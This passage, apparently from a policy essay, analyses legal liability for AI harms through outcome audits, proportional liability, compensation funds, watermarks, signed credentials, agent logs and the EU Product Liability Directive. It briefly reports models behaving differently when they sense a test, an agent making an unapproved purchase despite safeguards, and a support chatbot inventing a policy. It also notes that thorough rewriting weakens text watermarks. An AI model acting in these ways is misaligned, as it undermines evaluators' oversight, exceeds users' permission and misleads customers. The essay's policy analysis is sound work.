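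An outcome audit would also reduce a problem with testing models directly. Apollo Research says its earlier work with OpenAI showed that a model's behavior changes with its awareness of being tested. A model answering ordinary users is less likely to treat the conversation as a test. But the company would know about the audit and could make the soothing version milder for that year. This would be harder if the auditor could choose a past period without warning and use data the company already holds.

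### Whether publishing the results changes anything

Since 2010, mine owners that file reports with the SEC have had to include their US mines' safety records. These records were already on a government website, so the requirement only made them more prominent. Christensen, Floyd and colleagues (2017) compared these mines with mines whose owners do not file with the SEC. Relative to the other mines, injuries fell by 13%, safety citations by 11% and output per worker by about 0.9%. The lost output suggests that the owners changed how they ran the mines and did not just report fewer injuries.

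A public audit of face recognition also seems to have had an effect. In 2018, Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru tested how often three companies' software misjudged the sex of people in photographs. The software did worst on darker-skinned women. In *Actionable Auditing*, Raji and Buolamwini (2019) repeated the test on new versions of that software and on software from two other companies.

| Company | Error rate for darker-skinned women, first audit | Second audit |
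|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | 20.8% | 1.5% |
| IBM | 34.7% | 17.0% |
| Face++ | 34.5% | 4.1% |
| Amazon | Not tested | 31.4% |
| Kairos | Not tested | 22.5% |

All three companies in the first audit released new versions within seven months. Amazon and Kairos, which were not in that audit, could have read the published results and tested their own software, but their error rates were still high. This suggests that being named matters more than knowing about the problem, which doesn't fit the neglect view well. However, nobody had measured Amazon's and Kairos's earlier error rates, so they may have improved too. The first audit was also an output audit of a fault that engineers could fix with better training data. No comparable experiment shows what a company does when an audit finds that a popular feature harms its users.

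### DES and market-share liability

Publicity may not be enough to deter a company if the harmful feature makes money. To make the company pay for the excess harm an audit measures, courts have to relax the usual proof of causation, as US courts began to do in cases about the drug DES.

From the 1940s until 1971, doctors gave pregnant women a synthetic hormone called DES to prevent miscarriages. In 1971, Arthur Herbst and two colleagues compared eight young women who had a very rare vaginal cancer with 32 similar women who did not. Seven of the eight patients' mothers had taken DES while pregnant, and none of the other 32 mothers had. The cancer was so unusual in young women that a daughter who developed it could fairly easily show that DES was the cause. But about 200 companies had sold the drug, and after 20 years few families could find out which company's pills the mother had taken.

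In *Sindell v. Abbott Laboratories* (1980), the California Supreme Court let a daughter sue the makers of a substantial share of the DES on the market. Each company had to pay its market share of her damages unless it could prove it had not made the pills her mother took. Suppose 100 daughters each lost $1 million, and one company had sold 30% of the DES. Its pills probably injured about 30 of them. It would pay $300,000 in each case, or $30 million in total, which matches the harm it did. Under the threshold rule it would pay nothing, because it is only 30% likely to have injured any one daughter.

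Massachusetts declined to adopt market-share liability in 1982, while courts in Michigan and New York let daughters sue under different doctrines. Gifford wrote in 2006 that such cases were still exceptions, and that most victims of slow-developing diseases caused by interchangeable products received no compensation.

Market share is a poor measure of the harm each chatbot does, because chatbots are not interchangeable. If a cautious chatbot and a soothing one had equal numbers of users, their makers would pay the same under market-share liability, and neither would gain by making its chatbot safer. An outcome audit of each product would solve this problem. Market-share liability also assumes that some company's product caused the injury, and the families of people who died after a late diagnosis cannot show that.

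### Proportional liability in court

Those families would need proportional liability, under which each of the 110 would collect about 9% of its loss. Israel's Supreme Court considered such a rule in *Carmel Haifa Hospital v. Malul* (2010). A hospital had negligently delayed a Caesarean section, and the baby was born with disabilities that might have come from the delay or from her premature birth. The trial court awarded her 40% of full damages, and three Supreme Court judges reduced this to 20%.

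On rehearing, five of nine judges adopted a narrower rule. They would allow proportional liability only if a defendant repeatedly exposes a group of people to the same risk and the usual rule would always err in the same direction. For example, if a hospital's policy has a 20% chance of being the cause in every case, the hospital never pays under the usual rule, although it caused a fifth of the injuries. The four dissenters would have applied proportional liability even to a single injured person, as long as the defendant was clearly negligent and science could not settle the cause. One judge in the majority feared that liability would keep expanding at the public's expense.

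The chatbot's delays would fit the majority's rule better than a single birth does, because one design exposes millions of people to the same risk. A family would have to show that the group of victims exists, but would not have to name its members, and could use statistics to establish the probability. An outcome audit would supply evidence of both the group and the probability. The majority also let defendants invoke the rule when the probability is above 50%, so that they do not pay for cases they did not cause.

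Some US courts reach a similar result in medical malpractice cases by treating a lost chance of recovery as an injury in itself. In a 1983 case in Washington State, doctors were slow to diagnose a man's lung cancer, which cut his chance of survival from 39% to 25%. He would probably have died anyway, so the threshold rule would have given his family nothing. The court let the case proceed, and under the lost-chance approach the family could claim 14% of full damages. A chatbot that delays a diagnosis does the same kind of harm, but most states that accept this approach apply it only to medical malpractice.

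In May 2006, British judges applied proportional liability to employers who had exposed workers to asbestos. They ruled that each employer should pay only for its share of the risk, so a worker lost part of the compensation if some employers had gone bankrupt. Within three months, Parliament reversed the ruling for mesothelioma, the cancer at issue, and let victims collect full compensation from any one of those employers.

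Pelled (2021) argues in *All-or-Nothing, or Something* that proportional liability gives better incentives when the court and both parties are equally unable to know what happened. All three are equally unable to know which ten deaths the chatbot caused. But if the company knows more than everyone else, proportional liability can make it less careful than the threshold rule would. A chatbot company might know more if it had secretly measured the harm, so the case for proportional liability is stronger when audits are public.

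### Suits by states, funds and charges

A state can sue over the total harm without proving its case victim by victim. Gifford notes that 46 states settled with the tobacco companies even though they could not prove whose cigarettes had caused a given person's cancer. Under that 1998 agreement, the companies' yearly payments depend on how many cigarettes they sell, so the settlement works like a tax on each pack. The largest companies immediately raised their prices by 45 cents a pack. But a company that made its cigarettes half as deadly would pay the same per pack.

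Such suits can also fail. In February 2006, a Rhode Island jury held lead pigment makers liable for potentially billions of dollars, without proof that any particular company's product had poisoned any particular child. The state's supreme court overturned the verdict in 2008, partly because the companies no longer controlled the paint when it did the damage. An AI company would find that defense harder to use, because it usually runs its chatbot on its own servers.

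Lawmakers can instead set up a fund to compensate victims. In 1986, after lawsuits had driven some manufacturers out of the market, Congress created a program to compensate people injured by vaccines. The money comes from a tax of 75 cents a dose for each disease the vaccine prevents. If a child has an injury on an official list within a set time after the vaccination, the family does not have to prove that the vaccine caused it, though the government can show that something else did. *The AI Liability Puzzle and A Fund-Based Work-Around* (Erdélyi and Erdélyi, 2020) proposes similar schemes for AI harms that victims have little or no chance of proving in court, with AI companies paying at least part of the cost. The vaccine tax does not depend on how safe a manufacturer's product is. An AI fund that charged every company the same rate would likewise compensate victims without giving companies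 a reason to make their products safer.

A charge based on an outcome audit would give companies such a reason. In the example with 200 million users, the soothing version causes an estimated 1,800 extra deaths a year. At $1 million a death, the company would owe $1.8 billion, or $10 for each of the 180 million people who use that version. If switching everyone to the plainer version reduced the company's revenue by $4 a user, it would switch. Under the threshold rule it would owe nothing, so it would keep the soothing version.

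Regulators would have to decide how to handle the uncertainty, since the range of 660 to 2,940 deaths corresponds to a charge of roughly $3.70 to $16.30 a user. Charging for the low end would protect companies from bad luck, but it would also reward them for small audits. With a quarter as many people in each group, the auditor would expect about 550 deaths in one group and 500 in the other, and the range would include zero, so the company would pay nothing.

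Charging for the best estimate avoids this, but a harmless product will sometimes look dangerous by chance. Suppose the two versions were equally safe. If regulators charged the company whenever the audited version looked worse, and gave it no credit when that version looked better, the company would still pay about $230 million a year on average. Giving credit in those better years too would bring the average to zero.

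The rule must also cover companies that have done no audit. If regulators charged only when they had an estimate of harm, a company would save money by not measuring it, as Wagner argued about toxic chemicals. Regulators could charge a deliberately high rate for an unaudited product until its maker produced better evidence.

### Objections to paying for a measured excess

Proportional liability pays most of the money to families the chatbot did not harm. If each family loses $1 million, all 110 receive about $91,000, including the 100 whose relatives would have died anyway. The ten families the chatbot did harm get less than a tenth of their loss. Pelled thinks the traditional aim of private law, to make a wrongdoer repair the harm done to a particular victim, supports the ordinary rule in most disputes. The majority in *Malul* argued, however, that such victims would get nothing under the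 ordinary rule, and that a proportional rule at least makes the defendant's total payment correct.

Gifford doubts that courts can write the rules needed to replace proof of individual causation. Such proof determines who gets compensation and who pays for it, so a system that drops the requirement needs another way to decide both. Legislatures wrote rules on both points when they set up compensation for injured workers. The objection supports a fund or a charge created by statute, which also would not require pretending to know whom the product had harmed.

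Harms that overlap are harder to divide. Suppose 100 people would die without either of two chatbots, 110 would die if everyone used either one alone, and 130 would die if everyone used both. An audit that removed either chatbot would find 20 fewer deaths, so the two companies would pay for 40 deaths between them, although together they caused 30. The companies can also pay too little. If 110 people die whether everyone uses one chatbot or both, removing either one changes nothing, so neither company pays for the ten extra deaths. Auditors could deal with both problems by measuring the effect of removing the two chatbots together, but that requires competitors to cooperate in one experiment.

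A charge could also drive useful products off the market, as lawsuits threatened to do with vaccines. A medical chatbot may save people who would never have asked a doctor, but the company might shut it down if it has to pay for the deaths the chatbot causes and gets no credit for those it prevents. The size of this problem depends on what the chatbot is compared with. In the example, the company pays only for deaths that would not have happened with a plainer chatbot it already knows how to build, so it can avoid the charge without shutting down.

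A smaller developer with two million users could put a million people on each version, but it could reliably detect only effects at least about four times as large as the soothing chatbot's. Regulators could combine the results of many small companies and charge them all the same rate, but then each company would have little reason to make its own product safer.

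## Provenance and logs that link an outcome to a system

An outcome audit can show how many people a product harms without identifying them. For some other harms, a victim could prove exactly what happened if someone had kept the right record. Missing records are a particular problem with AI agents, which carry out tasks such as shopping with little supervision, because an agent's mistake may pass through several companies' software before it hurts anyone.

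*The Stick, the Carrot, and the Net* (Haykel, 2025) describes a minor case from February 2025, when OpenAI's agent Operator spent $31.43 of a reporter's money on eggs without his permission, despite OpenAI's safeguards against unapproved purchases. The reporter knew which agent was responsible because he was using it himself. A more serious error in a longer chain would be much harder to trace.

### Tracing one wrong order

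Suppose a patient asks an agent in her pharmacy's app to renew her blood thinner. She takes 1-milligram tablets, but the agent orders 5-milligram ones. She takes her usual number of tablets and is hospitalized with internal bleeding. One company trained the model, a second built the agent on it, and the pharmacy offers the agent to its customers. Any of the three, or the patient, could have caused the error.

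| Party | Possible mistake | Record that would settle it |
|---|---|---|
| Patient (user) | She asked for the wrong strength | Her instruction and her approval of the final order |
| Pharmacy (deployer) | It gave the agent an outdated prescription or turned off a pharmacist's check | The prescription data the agent received, and a history of the pharmacy's settings |
| Agent's builder | Its software changed the dose when it turned the model's reply into an order | A log of each request to the model, each reply and the order that followed |
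| Model's developer | Its model misread the prescription | The model's version and its exact reply |

It must also be possible to match one company's records to another's. If the builder's log shows a request at 10:02 and the developer handled thousands of requests in that minute, nobody can tell which reply belongs to the patient. The companies could solve this by attaching the same reference number to the request at every step.

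The last row may be the easiest to fill in. Trout, Koyejo and colleagues report in *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026) that more than 80% of AI deployments depend on three model providers, so a few companies hold most of the records at that end of the chain. The middle rows are harder because, as Hopkins and colleagues point out, one AI system's output often becomes another's input, so a dose could change several times before it reaches the pharmacy.

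### Signed credentials and watermarks

Content credentials are one tool for dealing with harm done by AI-generated content, such as a fake recording of a relative asking for money. A content credential is a signed label attached to a file. It follows a standard from the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), which Adobe, Microsoft, the BBC and others founded in 2021.

The program that creates a file writes a label describing how it did so, for example that a certain AI model generated an image on a certain date. It also calculates a hash, a short code that changes if anyone alters the file. It signs both with a secret key, and anyone can check the signature with the matching public key. If someone later edits the file in a program that supports the standard, that program adds its own signed entry.

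A valid credential proves that the holder of the key signed the label and that the file has not changed since, but not that the label is true. In September 2025, Nikon revoked its cameras' certificates after a photographer showed that one of the cameras would sign an image it should have rejected. A missing credential proves even less, because most files never had one and many platforms discard the label when they compress an upload.

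The second tool is a watermark, which is part of the content itself and so can survive when the label is lost. Google's SynthID slightly changes an image's pixels in ways that people don't notice but a detector can find. In text, the watermark is in the choice of words. *A Watermark for Large Language Models* (Kirchenbauer, Geiping and colleagues, 2023) describes a simple version. Before the model picks each word, the software uses a secret key and the preceding text to divide the vocabulary at random into "green" and "red" halves, then makes the model more likely to pick green words. SynthID uses a related method for text, in which the software samples several possible next words from the model and chooses among them using scores based on a secret key.

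A detector that has the key counts the green words. In ordinary text of *n* words, about half should be green, with a standard deviation of √(*n*/4). For 200 words, that is 100 green words, give or take 7. Chance alone would produce 140 or more less than once in ten million times. In a 20-word message with the same share of green words, 14 out of 20, the probability is about 6%, which is weak evidence. A watermark also requires a choice of words. When only one answer is correct, such as a dose of 1 milligram, the model has almost no way to embed one.

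Watermarks can survive a fair amount of editing. A later study by the same research group, *On the Reliability of Watermarks for Large Language Models* (2023), tested watermarked passages that people had rewritten. The watermark was still detectable from about 800 tokens (words or parts of words) on average, with a false alarm rate of one in 100,000. Google warns, however, that thorough rewriting greatly reduces its text detector's confidence. A detected watermark usually shows which company's system wrote the text, but not who asked for it or what they asked.

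Companies have adopted these tools unevenly. Google said in November 2025 that it had put SynthID on more than 20 billion pieces of content. In *Google is signing the EU AI Act Code of Practice on Transparency* (2026), Massin, Google's head of EU government affairs, lists Apple, ElevenLabs, Kakao, NVIDIA and OpenAI as its partners on transparency tools. But when Rijsbosch, van Dijck and Kollnig examined 50 widely used image generators for *Missing the Mark* (2025), only 38% had adequate machine-readable marking.

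Even a marked file may reach viewers without a warning. In October 2025, The Washington Post uploaded an AI-generated video with a content credential to eight social platforms, and only YouTube gave users any sign that it was not real. The same month, the publication Indicator reported that platforms had correctly labeled about 30% of more than 500 AI-generated test posts. In these tests, platforms often received the information but did not pass it on to viewers.

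### Identifiers and activity logs for agents

With an agent identifier, the company that runs an agent signs each request the agent sends to a website, and the website checks the signature against the company's published public key. OpenAI's ChatGPT agent has signed its requests this way since 2025. The signature proves which company's agent sent a request, but not who instructed the agent or whether it followed the instruction.

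Payment systems are starting to fill that gap. Under a protocol that Google announced in September 2025, a shopper signs a "mandate" stating what the agent may buy. If the patient had signed one for 1-milligram tablets, she could prove that the mistake was not hers.

Without an identifier, people may not realize that they are dealing with an AI system. Haykel describes how Sam, a support chatbot for the coding tool Cursor, told customers that they could use the tool on only one device. The chatbot had made up the policy. Many customers canceled their subscriptions before the company apologized and promised to label AI-generated replies. According to the *2025 AI Agent Index*, published in February 2026, 21 of 30 prominent agents had no documented practice of disclosing by default that they were AI.

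An activity log records what an agent did, including the instructions and data it received, the model's replies, the actions it took and any approvals it obtained. An ordinary log is weak evidence if the company that keeps it can edit it. To make changes detectable, the software can store a hash of the previous entry in each new one. If someone alters the tenth entry, its hash no longer matches the one stored in the eleventh. The company could still recalculate the hashes in every later entry, so an outsider should regularly receive a copy of the latest hash.

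A log of this kind records what happened and in what order, but not why the model misread a prescription. Engineers could, however, rerun the request to see how often the error recurs.

Insurers may require such records before the law does. Trout and colleagues, several of whom work for insurers, recommend that insurance companies encourage or require a structured forensic report before they settle a major claim over an AI agent. A business that could not reconstruct what its agent had done might then have trouble collecting on its policy. But Trout and colleagues report that insurers are starting to exclude AI risks from existing policies, which would weaken the incentive to keep records.

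### What happened when food became easier to trace

Food companies faced a similar problem, because a person who gets sick from a salad rarely knows which farm grew the lettuce. *Traceability, Liability, and Incentives for Food Safety and Quality* (Pouliot and Sumner, 2008) models a chain of farms, marketing firms and consumers. In the model, better tracing raises the cost of liability, which gives both farms and marketers a reason to supply safer food. Food in the model becomes less safe as the number of farms and marketers grows.

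A simplified version shows how one company's records affect another's incentives. Let *p* be the chance that a farm's food makes someone sick and *L* the damage. Let *t*₁ be the chance that the victim can trace the food to the marketer, and *t*₂ the chance that the marketer can trace it to the farm. The farm's expected liability is

*p* × *t*₁ × *t*₂ × *L*

Suppose the expected damage, *pL*, is $100,000 a year, *t*₁ is 0.5 and *t*₂ is 0.8. The farm expects to pay $40,000. A $30,000 precaution that halves the risk would prevent $50,000 of damage but save the farm only $20,000, so the farm will not buy it. If marketers improve their labels and *t*₁ rises to 0.9, the same precaution saves the farm $36,000 and becomes worth buying, even though the farm's own records have not changed. Similarly, a model developer's incentive to prevent dosing errors depends partly on whether the companies that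 build agents keep logs.

Tracing has this effect only if suppliers pay for the harm that investigators trace to them. *Do Inspection and Traceability Provide Incentives for Food Safety?* (2006) presents another model, in which a supplier's incentive depends on how accurate inspections are and what share of the costs the supplier bears.

The best evidence that tracing makes food safer comes from PulseNet, a network of US laboratories that began in 1996. The laboratories compare the DNA of bacteria taken from patients. Before PulseNet, two *Salmonella* cases in each of ten states would have looked like background illness. If the laboratories find the same strain in all 20 patients, investigators can look for a food the patients all ate, which makes a diffuse harm attributable.

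States joined PulseNet at different times, so Scharff, Besser and colleagues could compare illness rates before and after a state joined, using other states as a reference. *An Economic Evaluation of PulseNet* (2016) estimates that the network prevents about 276,000 illnesses a year by giving companies better information and making them more accountable, and that faster recalls prevent about 20,000 more. PulseNet costs public health agencies around $7 million a year and saves more than $500 million in medical costs and lost work.

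These estimates may be too high, because the government also introduced new safety rules for meat plants in the late 1990s. The study also can't fully separate the three views. A company that learns its plant is spreading *Salmonella* may clean it because it fears lawsuits, as the steering view predicts, or because it hadn't known about the problem before, as the neglect view predicts. Still, most of the estimated benefit came from changes in how companies operated rather than from removing contaminated food from stores.

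Careful companies also have reason to want tracing, because it can protect them from losing business when others cause harm. In *Traceability, food safety, and industry reputation* (2008), Pouliot and Sumner explain that when authorities cannot identify the source of tainted food, they often recall every supplier's product. In September 2006, the FDA warned Americans not to eat any fresh bagged spinach because of an outbreak that investigators later traced to a single field's harvest. Growers with clean fields lost sales too. An AI company with a safe agent could suffer similarly if websites responded to anonymous, badly behaved agents by blocking all agents.

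Even so, companies don't always welcome tracing. The US Department of Agriculture (USDA) notes that very few food companies advertise their safety, partly because even the most careful producer may have an outbreak, and a specific guarantee could add to its liability. USDA thinks companies may also avoid traceability. If so, voluntary schemes will tend to leave out some of the companies whose records victims need most.

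### Marking and logging rules as of December 2026

The EU AI Act requires companies whose systems generate images, audio, video or text to mark the output so that software can identify it as AI-generated. The requirement took effect on August 2, 2026. The *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), which amended the Act in July, gave companies until December 2 to comply for systems already on the market.

A voluntary code of practice explains how to comply with the Act. It calls for several layers of marking, including digitally signed metadata (Cuatrecasas, *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content*, 2026). About 190 organizations had signed it by the end of July, including Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI (European Commission, 2026). xAI, the maker of Grok, is not on the list. Companies that have not signed must still obey the Act.

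The rules on logs come later. The Act requires "high-risk" systems, such as those that screen job applicants or assess credit, to record events automatically. The companies that provide and deploy these systems must keep any logs they control for at least six months. The Omnibus postponed these duties to December 2, 2027, for systems that are high-risk because of how people use them, and to August 2, 2028, for AI in products that already have their own EU safety rules, such as medical devices. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) adds that if a system in the first group is on the market before the deadline, it needs to comply only if its maker substantially modifies it afterward. A company could therefore avoid the logging duty for some time by launching before the deadline and making no substantial changes. The pharmacy's agent might not count as high-risk.

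California's AI Transparency Act took effect on August 2, 2026, after legislators delayed it by seven months. It requires companies whose generative AI systems have more than a million monthly users to offer a free detection tool and to embed a hidden disclosure in the images, video and audio their systems create, naming the company and the system's version. The law does not cover text. If a company licenses its system to others, the contract must require them to preserve the system's ability to embed the disclosure. From January 2027, large platforms must show users any provenance information they detect and may not knowingly strip it out, which addresses the failure The Washington Post found.

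The pharmacy patient needs records of an agent's actions, so none of these marking rules would help her. Her best hope is a law that penalizes the company if it lacks records it should have kept.

### How the new Product Liability Directive handles missing evidence

The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024) replaces the 1985 product liability rules and explicitly treats software as a product. It applies to products put on the market from December 9, 2026, one day earlier than in the original text, which *Corrigendum to Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2026) corrected. Liability is strict, but the patient must still prove that the product was defective, that she suffered damage and that the defect caused it. The directive makes this easier in several steps.

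1. She presents enough facts and evidence to make her claim plausible, such as her old prescription, the order for stronger tablets and her hospital records.
2. The court then orders the company to disclose relevant evidence that it has. The order must be proportionate, and the court can protect trade secrets. It can also require the company to present the evidence in a form that is easy to understand, which matters if the evidence is a million lines of logs.
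3. If the company fails to disclose the evidence, the court presumes that the product was defective. It does the same if the patient shows that the product broke a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent this kind of damage, or that an obvious malfunction caused the damage.
4. Once the court accepts that the product was defective, it presumes that the defect caused her injury if the injury is typical of that defect. Bleeding is a typical result of too much blood thinner.
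5. If technical or scientific complexity still makes her case excessively difficult to prove, she needs to show only that a defect or a causal link is likely. The court then presumes whichever of the two she could not prove.
6. The company can rebut any of these presumptions with evidence of its own.

The last step gives the company a reason to keep records. Suppose 100 patients each claim $1 million, and complete logs would show that the agent caused 60 of the errors. With the logs, the company pays $60 million. If only 20 patients could prove their cases without logs under the ordinary rules, the company would save $40 million by keeping no records. But if the court presumes a defect and causation in all 100 cases, a company without logs has nothing to rebut them with and pays $100 million, which is $40 million more than it would have paid with logs. If the company is unsure what the court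 will do, keeping logs has the lower expected cost when the chance of a presumption is above 50%.

The directive does not guarantee that chance, because a company has to disclose only evidence "at the defendant's disposal", and one that never kept a log has none to disclose. Two other rules partly close this gap. According to the directive's preamble, a product breaks a mandatory safety rule if it lacks logging functions that the law requires. That will help few victims before the AI Act's logging duties begin in December 2027, and it will never help victims of systems that are not high-risk. The lack of a log may also qualify a case as excessively difficult to prove, but the patient would still need other evidence that a defect was likely.

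US federal law is weaker on this point. Judges can tell jurors to assume that lost electronic records were unfavorable to the company only if it should have expected a lawsuit when the records were lost and intended to keep the other side from using them. A company that routinely deletes its logs after 30 days is usually safe from this instruction.

The European directive also helps victims who cannot tell which company in the chain was at fault. If the model's developer and the agent's builder are both liable, the patient can recover full damages from either, and the two companies then divide the cost. Each needs records to avoid paying the other's share. A distributor becomes liable if it fails to name its supplier or a liable company in the EU within a month of a victim's request. The three-year deadline for suing starts only when the victim knows, or should know, who is responsible. A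 company therefore gains less by being hard to identify, although claims still expire after ten years, or 25 if an injury is slow to appear.

The directive has other gaps. It covers death, physical injury, medically recognized psychological harm, property damage and the loss of private data, but not purely financial losses, so the reporter could not have used it to recover the cost of his eggs. A company can also escape liability by proving that nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific knowledge of the time. It cannot rely on its own ignorance if others knew, but if nobody has studied a slow harm, there may be no knowledge for a court to consult. Wagner identified the same problem with toxic chemicals.

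Victims also depend on the national laws that put the directive into effect. Less than four months before the deadline, only Hungary, Croatia and Lithuania had passed theirs, according to Reed Smith's *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026). Another 12 of the 27 countries had drafts. Finland and Sweden proposed wording that might make the presumption for difficult cases easier to obtain. Finland also planned to keep denying companies the defense based on scientific knowledge.

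A second law would have covered some of the losses that the directive leaves out. In September 2022, the European Commission proposed an AI Liability Directive for fault-based claims, which could have included claims for financial losses and discrimination. O'Shaughnessy (2023), in *Five policy uses of algorithmic transparency and explainability*, describes it as a response to the difficulties that opaque algorithms create for legal liability. It would have let courts order companies to disclose evidence about high-risk systems and, under certain conditions, presume that a company's fault had caused the AI system's output. In February 2025, the Commission said it would withdraw the proposal because it saw no prospect of agreement, and it formally did so that October. Victims of these harms must now rely on each country's ordinary rules of proof.

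### What good records cannot solve

A record of where something came from does not show what it caused, so even perfect logs would not reveal which ten of the 110 patients the medical chatbot killed. Under the new directive, a court might decide that the chatbot's soothing manner was a defect and that death after a late diagnosis is typical of that defect, and so presume that the chatbot caused all 110 deaths. The company would reply that each death had a 91% chance of happening anyway. If the court accepted this argument, the company would pay nothing for the ten deaths it caused. Otherwise, it would pay for all 110.

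Logs would still be useful in such a case because they show auditors who used which version and when. Victims would also know whose product they had been exposed to, unlike the DES daughters.

The records most useful to a victim can also compromise the privacy of people who have no complaint. In the copyright case in which a court made OpenAI keep users' chats, the court later ordered the company to give the plaintiffs 20 million conversations, with identifying details removed, from users who were not part of the lawsuit. European privacy law also bars companies from keeping personal data longer than necessary. But if a company deletes its logs after the AI Act's minimum of six months, a victim who sues in the ninth year won't have them as evidence.

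Companies could reduce this conflict by keeping different records for different periods. The pharmacy agent's builder could keep the time, the model's version and the dose ordered for ten years, but delete the patient's conversation after six months unless she complains. It could also give her a copy of the conversation and keep only a hash of it. The hash would reveal almost nothing about her health, but if she later sued, it would show whether her copy was genuine. Relying on her copy works less well for harms that emerge slowly, because she would have to save the conversation for years without knowing she might need it.

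**Open models.** Some developers publish their models so that anyone can run them on their own computer. The developer then has no record of who uses the model or for what, and the person running it decides whether to mark its output. The directive also exempts free and open-source software that people develop or supply outside a business. But if the pharmacy's agent used such a model, the company that built the agent would still be liable for it and could still keep logs. From January 2027, California will forbid websites that host AI models from knowingly offering a generative system that does not add the required disclosures. These measures will do little about criminals who run a model at home.

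Stricter tracing may push harm toward systems that nobody traces. Suppose criminals commit 100 frauds a month with commercial AI systems, and better records drive 60 off those systems. If 40 of the 60 move to open models, tracing has prevented only 20, although the commercial companies' records will show a fall of 60. Legitimate companies could also shift, by replacing an identified agent with a browser tool that websites cannot distinguish from a human visitor. Banks and online stores could respond by refusing large transactions from agents without an identifier, though they would turn away some harmless ones. Courts could also treat the lack of an identifier as a defect if a reasonable company would have used one, so that companies could no longer avoid liability by leaving it out.
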